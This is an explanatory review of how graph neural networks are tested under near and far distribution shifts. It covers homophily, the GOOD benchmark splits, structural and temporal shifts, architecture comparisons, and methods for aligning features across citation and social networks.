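# Evaluating graph neural networks under near and far distribution shifts

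## What are near and far shifts for a graph model?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network. It computes a representation of each node by repeatedly combining the node's features with those of its neighbours, and uses the result to predict, for example, the subject of a scientific paper or a chemical property of a molecule. Researchers usually test a GNN on data very similar to its training data. But a GNN trained on a network of scientific papers may be used on papers from a later decade, another publisher's database, or a social network.

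A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the test data. The training graph (or graphs) is the source, and the test graph is the target. A shift is near when the source and target are the same kind of graph but differ in time, place, size or method of collection. It is far when they are different kinds of graph, so their features, labels and patterns of linking usually differ too.

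### Graphs, tasks and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In most of the datasets discussed here, each node also has a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it, and a label, the category that the model has to predict. Cora, a small citation network and a standard test graph, has 2,708 papers as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. Each paper's features record which words from a 1,433-word vocabulary it contains, and its label is one of seven subject classes.

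Graph models make predictions at three levels. In node classification, the model labels individual nodes, such as the papers in Cora. In edge classification, it predicts the type of relation between two nodes, such as entities in a knowledge graph. In a variant called link prediction, it predicts whether an edge exists. In graph classification, the model assigns one label to the whole graph, such as whether a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, inhibits HIV.

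Most GNNs handle all three by message passing. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes one layer as a routine in which every node collects information from its neighbours, transforms it, aggregates it, and updates its own representation. After one layer a node's representation depends on its immediate neighbours, and after two layers on their neighbours as well.

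The best-known version is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One GCN layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ is a table with one row per node, and $H^{(0)}$ holds the original features. The matrix $\tilde{A}$ has a 1 for each edge between two nodes and for each node's link to itself, so that a node keeps part of its own signal. $\tilde{D}$ holds each node's link count, including the self-link. It appears twice in the formula to divide what node *j* sends to node *i* by the square root of the product of their link counts, which stops highly connected nodes from dominating. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative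 numbers with zero.

Only $W^{(l)}$ comes from training, and the other quantities come from the graph the model is running on. The size of $W^{(l)}$ depends on the number of features, not the number of nodes, so weights trained on one graph can be used on a graph a thousand times larger if the feature lists match.

In a small example, a node has two neighbours, each of which also has two neighbours. With self-links, all three nodes have a link count of three, so every weight in the formula is one third and the layer (leaving $W$ and $\sigma$ aside) computes a plain mean. Each node has one feature between 0 and 1, which tends to be high in class A and low in class B, and the classifier predicts A when the value is above 0.5. The first node belongs to class A and has the value 0.6, just above the threshold. If both neighbours are in class A, with a value of 0.9 each, the mean is 0.8, which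 is further above the threshold. If both are in class B, with values of 0.1 and 0.2, the mean is 0.3 and the classifier wrongly predicts B.

### Homophily, and why a learned rule can fail elsewhere

Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share a label. A common measure is the edge homophily ratio *h*, the fraction of edges that join two nodes with the same label (*Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks*, 2020). Graphs with *h* near 1 are strongly homophilous, and graphs with *h* near 0 are heterophilous. Real graphs cover most of this range. *Evaluating Progress in Graph Foundation Models* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists *h* as 0.81 for Cora and 0.80 for Pubmed, both citation networks, but 0.24 for Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages, and 0.12 for Texas, which links the web pages of a university department.

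Averaging over neighbours works on Cora and fails on Texas, as one would expect, but it also works on Chameleon. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (Ma, Shah and colleagues, 2021) reports that a GCN trained on Chameleon reached 68% accuracy, against 48% for a network that ignores the edges. The paper's explanation starts with a toy graph in which every edge joins a blue node, with feature 0, to an orange node, with feature 1. After one round of averaging over neighbours (without self-links), every blue node has the value 1 and every orange node the value 0, so the classes are as easy to tell apart as before. For a GCN to work, nodes of one class must have similar neighbourhoods, and those neighbourhoods must differ from the ones around other classes.

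A model trained on the toy graph learns that an average near 1 means "blue". On another graph with the same features, where blue nodes link only to blue nodes and orange only to orange, an average near 1 means "orange". The model therefore gets every node in the second graph wrong, although a GCN trained on either graph alone would get every node in that graph right.

The same reversal follows from a random-graph model that Ma and colleagues analyse. Let there be two classes, with average feature vectors $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. An edge joins two nodes of the same class with probability *p* and two nodes of different classes with probability *q*. After averaging, nodes of class 0 centre on

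$$\frac{p\,\mu_0 + q\,\mu_1}{p+q}$$

and averaging lowers the error of the best linear classifier for any node with more than $(p+q)^2/(p-q)^2$ neighbours. That threshold is the same, about 1.6, whether *p* is nine times *q* or *q* is nine times *p*, so in both graphs two neighbours are enough for averaging to help. But in the first graph class 0 centres on $0.9\mu_0 + 0.1\mu_1$ and in the second on $0.1\mu_0 + 0.9\mu_1$, which is exactly where class 1 sat in the first. A classifier fitted to one graph would mislabel most nodes of the other. When *p* equals *q* the threshold is infinite: neighbours then carry no information about the class, and averaging helps nobody.

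Ma and colleagues also altered real graphs. They added edges between nodes of different classes in Cora, following a fixed pattern, until *h* fell from 0.81 to 0.25. A GCN trained on the altered graph reached 86% accuracy, higher than on the original. Accuracy dropped when they placed more of the new edges at random. They trained a new model on each version, so the experiment is evidence about what a GCN can learn within one graph, but it doesn't test how a model trained on the original Cora would perform on the altered one.

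A single value of *h* is therefore a weak measure of how similar two graphs are. It also depends on the number of classes. When edges are placed at random, *h* is about 0.5 with two equally common classes and about 0.14 with seven. It also averages over very different neighbourhoods. *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) defines a local ratio, the share of a node's edges that lead to its own class, and finds that this ratio varies widely within many real graphs.

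### What can shift

Most published GNN scores come from in-distribution tests, in which training and test examples share a distribution. Kipf and Welling's test on Cora is typical, and its test data is about as close to the training data as it can be. They trained on 20 labelled papers per class and tested on 1,000 other papers from the same network. The training input already included the test papers' words and citations, and left out only their labels.

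In an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, the training and test distributions differ. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as finding the predictor with the lowest expected loss on the test distribution, which is unknown during training. Nobody can minimise this loss directly without data from that distribution, so every method relies on some assumption about what stays the same between the two distributions.

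Two standard kinds of distribution shift differ in what changes between training and test. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs *P(X)* changes while *P(Y|X)*, the relation between the input *X* and the label *Y*, stays fixed. In concept shift, *P(Y|X)* changes. For a graph, *X* includes both features and edges. *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark built around this distinction, illustrates both shifts with handwritten digits turned into coloured graphs. Test digits in colours that were absent from training are an example of covariate shift, since colour has no bearing on which digit it is. Concept shift occurs if most training graphs of one colour show a 3 and most test graphs of that colour show a 7.

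Citation networks give less artificial examples. A model trained on papers with short reference lists may be tested on papers with long ones, with the same set of subject labels. If the same words and citation patterns still indicate the same subjects, the shift is covariate. The reversed toy graph is a concept shift because the same neighbourhood average goes with the opposite label. Covariate and concept shifts are harder to separate in real data than in theory. Gui and colleagues note that their concept shifts unavoidably also change *P(X)* somewhat.

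Both definitions also assume that source and target have the same possible inputs and the same labels. Cora, whose labels are seven subjects, and a social network whose labels are types of user have no common *P(Y|X)* that could stay fixed or change. A researcher must first choose a mapping between the two, and the kind of shift that remains depends partly on that choice.

### Generalisation, adaptation and detection

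"Handling" a shift can mean three different tasks, and a method's score on one is weak evidence of how it would do on the others. *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates them by what the method may use. In generalisation, training uses no target data. In the two kinds of adaptation, the method uses some target data, either together with the source graph from the start or later, when only the trained model and the target graph are available. Adaptation does not require target labels, so a method that trains on the target's unlabelled nodes and edges is adapting, even if its score appears in a column headed "unsupervised". Where labels are available, papers usually count them per class, so *K*-shot adaptation uses *K* labelled target examples of each class and zero-shot use has none.

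The terms "near" and "far" have a settled meaning in detection, the task of flagging inputs that are unlike the training data. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for image classifiers, a near set contains new classes in a similar style, and a far set contains new classes in an obviously different style. For a model trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, photographs of other objects are near and handwritten digits are far. *Unifying Unsupervised Graph-Level Anomaly Detection and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) applies the terms to whole graphs and finds near examples harder to detect than far ones. This does not imply that near shifts are also harder for transfer, because the strangeness that makes a graph easy to flag does not help a model label its nodes.

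### Four steps from near to far

*A Survey of Cross-domain Graph Learning* (Zhao, Zi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of transfer between graphs, which give a rough scale from near to far: limited, where source and target come from one field and share their attributes; conditional, where a common format such as text can bridge the differences; and open, where the graphs may be arbitrary. Shifts within a single graph add a fourth level at the near end.

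| Step | The target is | Example | Features and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | another part of the same graph | later papers in one citation network | same features, same labels |
| 2 | another graph of the same kind, with the same features | one university's Facebook network to another's | same features, usually the same labels |
| 3 | another kind of graph, with comparable features | papers to products, both described in text | comparable features, different labels |
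| 4 | another kind of graph, with different features and labels | Cora to a network of music listeners | no shared features or labels |

The first two steps are near shifts and the last two are far. Tests from one citation network to another are often at step 2. Zhao and colleagues mention ACMv9, Citationv1 and DBLPv7, three networks built from the same academic database that researchers treat as separate domains. But some citation networks differ more than these do. Papers in Pubmed have 500 features and fall into three classes, while papers in Cora have 1,433 features and fall into seven, so the weights of a GCN trained on Cora do not fit Pubmed's feature table. Although the two networks are near in subject matter, testing across them has the practical difficulties of step 4.

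A citation-to-social test normally belongs at step 4. It moves to step 3 if both graphs come with text, because one language model can then turn a paper's abstract and a user's profile into vectors of the same length. A test's step therefore depends on both the pair of graphs and how the researcher represents them. Some graphs have no text, and Zhao and colleagues give brain networks as an example.

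Researchers have no agreed formal boundary between near and far shifts, and the concept of a "domain" does not provide one. A domain is roughly a group of graphs that share a data-generating process, such as citation networks, but Zhao and colleagues observe that researchers typically set the boundaries between domains by hand. *SAMGPT* (2025), a method for training one model on several graphs, treats every dataset as its own domain, so even a transfer between two citation networks is "cross-domain". Yu and colleagues classify domains along two axes, topic and format. The topic domain is what a graph describes, such as papers and citations or users and their interactions. The format domain is how the graph represents them: with one type of node or several, static or changing, homophilous or not.

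Two graphs can be close in topic but far apart in homophily. By topic, Cora is closer to ogbn-mag, a large citation network with several types of node, than to Photo, a graph of Amazon products. But in Yu and colleagues' list, Cora's homophily is 0.81, much closer to Photo's 0.83 than to ogbn-mag's 0.30. Several groups have proposed numerical distances that might settle which graph is nearer, but Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* that the field still lacks principled tools for measuring how hard it is to transfer between two graph domains, independently of the model used.

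## How well do models hold up when the graphs stay of the same kind?

Near shifts are easier to test than far ones, because a GNN trained on the source runs unchanged on the target. Accuracy nearly always drops in these tests, by one to fifty points. The size of the drop depends heavily on how the researcher separates source from target.

### How GOOD divides a dataset

Much of the later work on near shifts starts from GOOD, a benchmark by Gui and colleagues with 11 datasets, six for predictions about whole graphs and five for predictions about nodes. For each dataset, they chose one or two properties that should not determine the label, such as the year of a paper or the size of a molecule. GOOD calls each value of such a property a "domain", so papers from 2015 and 2016 can count as two domains. The 17 combinations of dataset and property each come in three versions, with a covariate shift,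 a concept shift or no shift, for a total of 51 splits.

One of the datasets is a citation network of 169,343 arXiv computer science papers in 40 subject areas. To create a covariate shift by degree, Gui and colleagues sort the papers by their number of citation links and cut the sorted list, so that training and test papers have different degrees. For the split by year, they sort by date instead. The resulting parts are the same sizes as those in the dataset's standard split, which uses papers up to 2017 for training and papers from 2019 onwards for testing.

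In the concept shift by degree, papers of every degree appear in both the training and the test data, but the relationship between degree and subject differs between the two. Gui and colleagues merge the 40 subjects into two groups and assign each paper to a part of the data with a probability that depends on its degree and subject group. Suppose most low-degree training papers belong to group A and most high-degree ones to group B, while the test papers show the opposite pattern. A model that learned to use degree as a clue to the subject will guess wrong.

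Both kinds of split label papers as training or test papers without dividing the network. Training papers can therefore cite test papers, so the shift between training and test data is a near one. The Twitch and WebKB splits create slightly farther shifts because they separate users by language and web pages by university.

The table gives the scores of a GCN trained in the ordinary way, first on test data like the training data and then on shifted test data. The Cora dataset here is a larger version with 70 classes.

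| Dataset and property | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, number of distinct words | 70.4 → 64.9 | 66.1 → 64.6 |
| Cora, degree | 72.3 → 56.3 | 68.7 → 60.5 |
| arXiv, year | 72.7 → 71.1 | 74.8 → 67.3 |
| arXiv, degree | 77.5 → 58.9 | 75.3 → 63.0 |
| Twitch, language | 70.7 → 49.0 | 80.3 → 57.3 |
| WebKB, university | 38.3 → 14.3 | 65.0 → 27.8 |

Covariate shift lowers the score on arXiv by 1.6 points when the papers are split by year and by 18.6 points when the same papers are split by degree. Concept shift lowers the score more than covariate shift in the split by year but less in the split by degree, so neither type is reliably harder. The WebKB score of 14.3% is below the 20% expected from random guessing among its five classes, though the test set has only 126 pages.

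The shift probably explains only part of these gaps. In the arXiv split by degree, the in-distribution score of 77.5% is 4.5 points higher than the score on a random split of the same papers. Gui and colleagues suggest that random splits are harder because their training data is more varied. Papers on the training side of the cut may also be easier to classify, in which case some of the 18.6-point gap would remain for a model trained on the test side. GOOD does not include results for such a model.

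Gui and colleagues also compared nine methods designed for shifted data with ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training data (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM). Some of the nine penalise differences between groups within the training data. GroupDRO, for example, concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest error. Mixup trains on blends of pairs of examples. The gains were small. On the covariate split of arXiv by year, all eight methods that fit in memory, including ordinary training, scored between 70.8% and 71.3%. GroupDRO came first more often than any other method, but on only 8 of the 34 shifted splits.

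### How validation data changes the winner

Training a neural network produces a series of slightly different models, and the researcher keeps the one with the best score on a validation set. GOOD has two validation sets, one that resembles the training data and one that is shifted in the same property as the test set, but usually to a different value. In the covariate split of the coloured digits, for example, the training graphs have five colours, the shifted validation graphs have a sixth and the test graphs have a seventh.

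The choice of validation data can matter more than the training method. On the Twitch concept split, ordinary training scored 48.6 on the shifted test data when Gui and colleagues picked the model with in-distribution validation data, and 57.3 when they used shifted validation data. The second model did worse on in-distribution test data, scoring 71.1 against 80.3. On a concept split of the HIV molecules by size, the same change raised the shifted score from 44.8 to 63.3. That score is the ROC-AUC, the percent chance that a model rates a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 50, so the model picked with in-distribution data did worse than chance, while the one picked with shifted data was moderately useful.

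The choice of validation data can also reverse a ranking. Of the nine methods that Gui and colleagues ran on the Twitch concept split, Mixup came first and GroupDRO eighth with in-distribution validation data, and the two swapped places with shifted validation data. A paper that reported only one of these rankings would recommend a method that did badly in the other.

Shifted validation data led to the better model on most splits, but on CBAS, a synthetic graph with coloured nodes, it lowered the covariate score from 77.6% to 76.0%. Using shifted validation data also requires labelled examples that differ from the source in roughly the way the target does. Someone who wants to classify next year's papers has no labels for them, but can imitate the shift by training on older papers and validating on the most recent ones.

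### Splits that need only the graph

Many graph datasets have no dates or other metadata to split by. Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, therefore build splits from the links alone. They compute one number for each node, sort the nodes by it, and treat the first half as in-distribution and the second half as shifted. Training uses 30% of all nodes, all from the first half. The main test uses the most shifted 40% of all nodes.

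Their popularity split uses PageRank, a measure of importance that search engines made famous. PageRank is the vector $\pi$ that satisfies

$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,A D^{-1}\pi + \alpha\,p$$

where $A$ records which nodes are linked and $D$ holds their link counts. It gives the share of time that a random walker would spend at each node if, at every step, the walker followed a random link with probability $1-\alpha$ and otherwise jumped to a node drawn from the distribution $p$. In the popularity split, $p$ is uniform and the least important nodes form the test set. This imitates a project that labels the most cited papers or most visited pages first.

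For the locality split, every jump returns the walker to one fixed node, the one with the highest PageRank. Nodes near it get high values and become the training data, much as they would if someone collected a social network by following links outwards from one user. The third split, by density, uses the clustering coefficient

$$c_i = \frac{2\gamma_i}{d_i(d_i-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node *i* and $\gamma_i$ the number of links among those neighbours. A value of 1 means that all the neighbours are linked to each other. Training uses nodes in tightly knit neighbourhoods and testing uses nodes in loose ones.

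With a three-layer GCN and ordinary training, the locality split was the hardest on average, but results varied widely between datasets. On Photo, the Amazon product graph, accuracy fell from 93.7% near the central node to 64.7% far from it, while on a network of computer science co-authors it fell by about one point. The locality split also changes how common each class is, so the nodes differ in more than their distance from the central node.

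The ranking of the three shifts depends on where the cut falls. Bazhenov and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller shifted sets and found these average drops, as a percentage of in-distribution accuracy:

| Shifted share of nodes | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.4 | 13.6 | 5.5 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 6.4 | 1.0 | 10.6 |

When 90% of the nodes are in-distribution, they cover nearly every region of the graph, so the locality split loses almost all its effect, while the density test contains only the most unusual nodes. Locality shift is the hardest in only one of the table's three rows.

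Simple methods did well here too, with Mixup and an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained models, usually ranking above the more elaborate methods. They didn't do well everywhere. On the popularity split of Amazon's computer products, Mixup scored 66.8% on the shifted nodes, compared with 83.2% for ordinary training. Bazhenov and colleagues also changed the network itself. They replaced one of the three graph layers with a step that processes each node separately, added shortcuts between layers, and switched to a layer that treats a node's own features separately from its neighbours'. On the popularity and density splits, these changes improved accuracy on shifted nodes for five of seven datasets and made none clearly worse.

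### Tests on whole unseen graphs

A stricter test uses separate graphs, so that no test node is linked to any training node. Two widely used tests of this sort follow a protocol from *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which also introduced a method called EERM. EERM edits the links of the training graph to create artificial variations, then trains a model to have a low and even error across them.

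The Twitch and Facebook-100 tests both use shifted validation data, taken from different networks than the training data. The Twitch test uses seven friendship networks among users of the streaming platform, one for each language region. The task is to predict whether a streamer uses explicit language. Researchers train on the German network, validate on the English one and test on the other five. In the Facebook-100 test, each graph is the friendship network of one American university in 2005, and the task is to predict each user's gender. Researchers train on three universities, such as Johns Hopkins, Caltech and Amherst, validate on Cornell and Yale, and test on others, such as Penn and Brown.

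Researchers run a similar test on three citation networks, ACMv9, DBLPv7 and Citationv1. These give six tasks, since ACM to DBLP and DBLP to ACM count separately. Researchers usually treat them as adaptation tasks, in which training also uses the target's unlabelled graph, so the scores are not comparable with those on Twitch, where training uses only the German network.

More recent results on the Twitch and Facebook-100 protocol are by Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Complementary Supervised and Self-Supervised Representations for Out-of-Distribution Graph Learning*. Their method, Co-Train, trains two GNNs side by side. One learns from the labels. The other is self-supervised, which means that it learns from the graph without labels, for instance by learning to distinguish real nodes from nodes in a scrambled copy. For each node, Co-Train adds the two representations:

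$$z = z_{s} + g \odot z_{ssl}$$

Here $z_s$ is learned from labels and $z_{ssl}$ through self-supervision. The gate $g$ is a list of learned numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each element of $z_{ssl}$ to use. The idea is that patterns in the graph's structure may be more stable than patterns learned from labels, which may hold only in the training graph.

The next table shows ROC-AUC on the five unseen Twitch networks. GCNII is a variant of the GCN with shortcuts that carry information from early layers to later ones. The Co-Train rows use the scrambled-copy version described above.

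| Method and network | Spanish | French | Portuguese | Russian | Taiwanese | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, GCN | 54.6 | 52.3 | 49.9 | 51.3 | 51.6 | 51.9 |
| Co-Train, GCN | 64.7 | 63.6 | 62.8 | 55.8 | 56.8 | 60.7 |
| Ordinary training, GCNII | 63.2 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 55.0 | 58.2 | 59.4 |
| EERM, GCNII | 63.4 | 60.3 | 61.2 | 54.8 | 58.1 | 59.6 |
| Co-Train, GCNII | 66.1 | 65.1 | 64.4 | 56.5 | 59.3 | 62.3 |

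Co-Train scores highest on all five networks with both GCN and GCNII. But switching from GCN to GCNII under ordinary training raises the mean score by 7.5 points, while adding Co-Train to GCNII raises it by only 2.9. With a third architecture, ordinary training beats Co-Train on the Taiwanese network, 57.6 to 56.9. The best score on the Russian network, 56.5, is still close to chance.

Facebook-100 scores are lower still. On Penn, ordinary training reached about 51% accuracy and Co-Train about 54%, depending on which universities were used for training. Always guessing the more common gender would score at least 50%. On Brown, Co-Train scored between 54% and 57%, but an older self-supervised method did better in one of the three combinations of training universities. The published Brown results for EERM and ordinary training are almost identical, down to the standard deviations, which suggests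 a copying error. They therefore can't be used to compare those two methods.

Hao and colleagues also tested shifts in time by training on arXiv papers up to 2011 and testing on three later periods. Ordinary training reached 42.6% on papers from 2014–2016 and 37.2% on those from 2018–2020, while Co-Train reached 49.8% and 45.2%. These figures are far below the 71% in GOOD's split of the same dataset by year. GOOD trains on papers up to 2017 and therefore has more training papers and a shorter gap between training and test papers. The phrase "the temporal shift on arXiv" is thus ambiguous unless the years are given.

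Less than half of Co-Train's advantage on arXiv seems to come from combining the two kinds of learning. When Hao and colleagues trained each half of the system alone, the better half scored within about three points of the full method, still well above the ordinary baseline. The best arXiv scores in the study came from a different technique, which averages each paper's representation with those of its neighbours, then assigns each test paper to the class whose average representation is most similar to its own. This technique reached 56.7% on the latest period.

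Under some shifts, every method performs poorly. Hao and colleagues trained models to flag illicit payments in a graph of Bitcoin transactions and tested them on nine successive later periods. They measured performance with F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Co-Train with GCNII and the better of its two self-supervised methods scored 95 in the first period and 76 in the eighth, by which time ordinary training had fallen to 59. In the ninth period, all 20 combinations of method and network scored between 47 and 51.

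### Graph transformers against message passing

The Twitch results suggest that the architecture can matter as much as the training method. In *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities*, Niv and Rabin (2025) tested this directly by comparing a pure graph transformer, a message-passing network and a hybrid called GPS that combines the two in every layer, all with similar numbers of trainable parameters. A graph transformer uses learned weights to let each node draw on every other node in the graph, not only its neighbours. All the tests used covariate splits from GOOD in which the model classifies whole graphs, and Niv and Rabin selected models using in-distribution validation data.

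| Shifted accuracy, ordinary training | Message passing | Pure transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, new colour | 28.7 | 23.4 | 87.0 |
| Motifs, larger graphs | 37.2 | 88.3 | 84.2 |
| Motifs, new base graph | 47.2 | 92.5 | 92.2 |
| Sentences, new length | 69.6 | 78.2 | 80.9 |

In the motif datasets, the label depends on a small pattern attached to a larger base graph, and the shift changes the size or type of that base. The hybrid averaged 86% over the four tests. Message passing averaged 55% even with the better of two specialised training methods on each dataset. The pure transformer failed on the digits, but it had not learned that task well, scoring 46% even on digits in familiar colours.

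The message-passing baseline is weaker than it needed to be. Gui and colleagues reported 51% and 70% on the two motif tests and 78% on the sentences, using the same splits and model selection method. Niv and Rabin's network includes an extra node connected to all the others, which Gui and colleagues had left out on the motif data because it did not help. Against the stronger baseline, the hybrid's lead shrinks from 11 points to 3 on the sentences but stays at about 60 on the digits. The hybrid therefore has a real advantage on some shifts, but none of the four tests involves classifying nodes, such as those in a citation or social network.

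### Four shifts and twelve methods

*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It runs twelve methods through reliability tests that include four near shifts. Two methods use only the links, three are ordinary supervised GNNs, two are self-supervised, and five are graph foundation models, which developers pre-train on one or more graphs for reuse on new graphs and tasks. For all but the two link-only methods, the input was the same, with one language model turning the text attached to each node or edge into a list of 768 numbers.

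| Shift | Source and target | Methods | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | well-connected nodes, then poorly connected ones, in six graphs | 12 | GraphMAE, average drop of 6.75 points |
| Time | arXiv papers up to 2010, then from 2017 | 12 | OFA, drop of 9.6 points |
| Scaffold | molecules with one set of core structures, then with others | 10 | GraphSAGE on BACE, drop of 9.7; UniGraph2 on Tox21, drop of 5.4 |
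| Entities | knowledge graphs with new entities at test time | 10 | BGRL on WN18RR, 0.231; OFA on FB15K237, 0.186 |

The link-only methods could not run on the last two shifts. The scores in the bottom row are mean reciprocal ranks. A model gets 1 when it ranks the correct answer first, one half when it ranks it second, and so on.

Five different methods win the six cells in this table, and no family of methods wins throughout. GraphMAE and BGRL are self-supervised, OFA and UniGraph2 are foundation models, and GraphSAGE is an ordinary GNN from 2017. OFA's result on the time shift needs a caveat because the model may have been pre-trained on papers from the test years. Guo and colleagues pre-trained the self-supervised and foundation models on nine graphs, including arXiv.

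The rankings of the ten methods on the two knowledge graphs are closer to opposite than to identical. OFA ranks first on FB15K237 and last on WN18RR, while BGRL ranks seventh on FB15K237 and first on WN18RR. The rank correlation is about −0.4, on a scale from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. On the two molecule datasets, the methods' scores under shift agree more closely, with a correlation of about 0.8. Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on only ten methods. Still, the results suggest that a ranking can carry over between two datasets with the same kind of shift, but not reliably.

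The size of the drop is also a poor guide to which model is best. UniGraph2 had the smallest drop on Tox21, but it also had the lowest score of all ten methods on the shifted molecules, because it started lowest. On BACE, GraphSAGE fell from 66.7 to 56.9 and OFA from 84.0 to 66.6. Although OFA lost far more, it scored about as well on the shifted molecules as GraphSAGE did on familiar ones, so OFA is the better choice for classifying the shifted molecules.

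Guo and colleagues conclude that users should choose a method according to the shift they expect. This is sensible, but the knowledge graphs show that identifying the type of shift may not be enough.

### From near shifts to far ones

A good near-shift score is evidence that the relation a model learned between features, links and labels still holds in another year, place or part of a network. This may be all that matters to someone who will use the model on such data. A classifier that scores less than two points lower on papers from 2019 than on papers up to 2017 is probably fit for a year or two of new papers.

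A good score on these near-shift tests is much weaker evidence about how a model will do on a graph of another kind, because the target's features and labels mean the same as the source's. A GNN can do well on the papers from 2019 just by learning which words go with which subjects, since those words have kept their meaning. That knowledge is useless on a network of Twitch users whose features are the games they play. The model may also have learned something more general, such as when to trust a node's neighbours, but its near-shift score would look the same either way.

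Poor scores under near shifts don't show that a model will also do poorly under far shifts. Models do badly on unseen Twitch networks, but in GOOD's covariate split the GCN scored only 70.7 even on users like those it had trained on. The features may be weak predictors of the label, in which case a model could score higher on a very different kind of graph with more informative features.

When a model is trained on a citation graph and tested on a social graph, its score also depends on how the researcher maps one graph's features onto the other's. With a bad mapping, a model that did well on every near shift can still score badly.

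## How can a model trained on a citation network be run on a social network at all?

A GCN trained on Cora cannot run unchanged on most social networks because its weight matrices have the wrong dimensions. To test it on one, a researcher has to make the two graphs' features comparable and give the model a way to predict labels it has never seen. All the methods for doing this use some information about the target network, from the names of its classes to more than 150,000 labelled nodes.

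### Why the weights do not fit

Suppose a two-layer GCN trained on Cora represents each node with 64 numbers between its layers. Its first weight matrix turns 1,433 word features into those 64 numbers, so it is 1,433 × 64. The second turns the 64 numbers into a score for each of seven paper topics, so it is 64 × 7.

LastFM Asia is a network of 7,624 users of a music service, with 128 features per user and 18 classes. Leaving aside the averaging over neighbours, the first layer would have to compute

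$$\underbrace{X}_{7624\,\times\,128}\;\underbrace{W^{(0)}}_{1433\,\times\,64}$$

This product is undefined, because the number of columns in $X$ has to equal the number of rows in $W^{(0)}$. The output layer doesn't fit either, since it would return seven scores per user when the task has 18 classes. The 64 × 64 middle matrices of a deeper GCN do fit, but they are only useful after the first layer, which doesn't fit.

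Matching feature dimensions would not be enough either. The arXiv citation network and LastFM Asia both have 128 features per node, so the first layer of a GCN trained on arXiv would run on LastFM Asia without an error. But the arXiv features come from the words of a paper and the LastFM features from the artists a user likes, so the output would be meaningless. Labels have the same problem. The citation network Citeseer and BlogCatalog, a network of bloggers, both have six classes, but class 3 in one is unrelated to class 3 in the other.

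### Projecting features to a common size

The simplest repair is to convert every feature list to the same length *d*. Tong, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *More Domains, No Gains?*, do this with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of compressing a large table into a few columns. Their method, FLO, prepares each graph as follows:

$$X = \mathrm{RowNorm}\big(\mathrm{Pad}_d(\tilde{X}V)\big), \qquad \tilde{X} = \mathrm{RowNorm}(X^{\mathrm{raw}})$$

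RowNorm scales each node's feature vector to length 1. The columns of $V$ are up to *d* leading right singular vectors of $\tilde{X}$, the perpendicular directions that retain as much of the table's total squared size as possible. Multiplying by $V$ replaces a node's features with its coordinates along those directions. If there are fewer than *d* directions, $\mathrm{Pad}_d$ fills the remaining columns with zeros.

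With *d* = 64, Cora's 2,708 × 1,433 table becomes 2,708 × 64 and LastFM Asia's 7,624 × 128 table becomes 7,624 × 64, so the same 64 × 64 weight matrix works on both. The procedure needs no labels, but it uses the features of every node in the target network, including the test nodes.

After SVD, two papers with similar words usually have similar coordinates within their graph, and so do two users with similar tastes. But the same column can mean different things in different graphs, because each graph has its own $V$. Column 2 might separate theoretical papers from applied ones in Cora and pop fans from metal fans in LastFM Asia. A layer that has learned to add column 2 to column 5 would then be adding unrelated things. Even the sign of a column is arbitrary, since negating a singular vector gives an equally valid one.

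In *Turning Tabular Foundation Models into Graph Foundation Models*, Eremeev, Bazhenov and colleagues (2025) argue that compressing features can lose information and that it is unclear whether the compressed features transfer between graphs. Some methods add learned parameters for each source dataset to align the graphs. Tong and colleagues found that several such methods gained little from extra source graphs, and they regard alignment as necessary but not sufficient for transfer.

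### Using text as a shared input

If nodes in both graphs come with text, a language model can give the feature columns a common meaning. ZeroG, a method for transfer between datasets (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), uses one language model to turn each node's text into 768 numbers, whether the text is a paper's abstract or a product description. The columns still have no simple names, but similar texts get similar vectors in every graph.

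An arXiv paper and an Instagram profile then have feature lists of the same length and in the same space, so a model trained on a citation network can be tested on a social network such as Instagram. *Can GNN be Good Adapter for LLMs?* (2024) describes a graph of 11,339 Instagram users, where the edges are follow relationships and the text is each user's personal introduction. The task is to tell commercial users from normal ones.

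The two kinds of text are still very different. *ZeroGAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models on unseen graphs, using datasets in which arXiv papers average 233 tokens (words or parts of words) and Instagram profiles average 32. A shared encoder makes the vectors comparable, but it can't add information that a short profile lacks.

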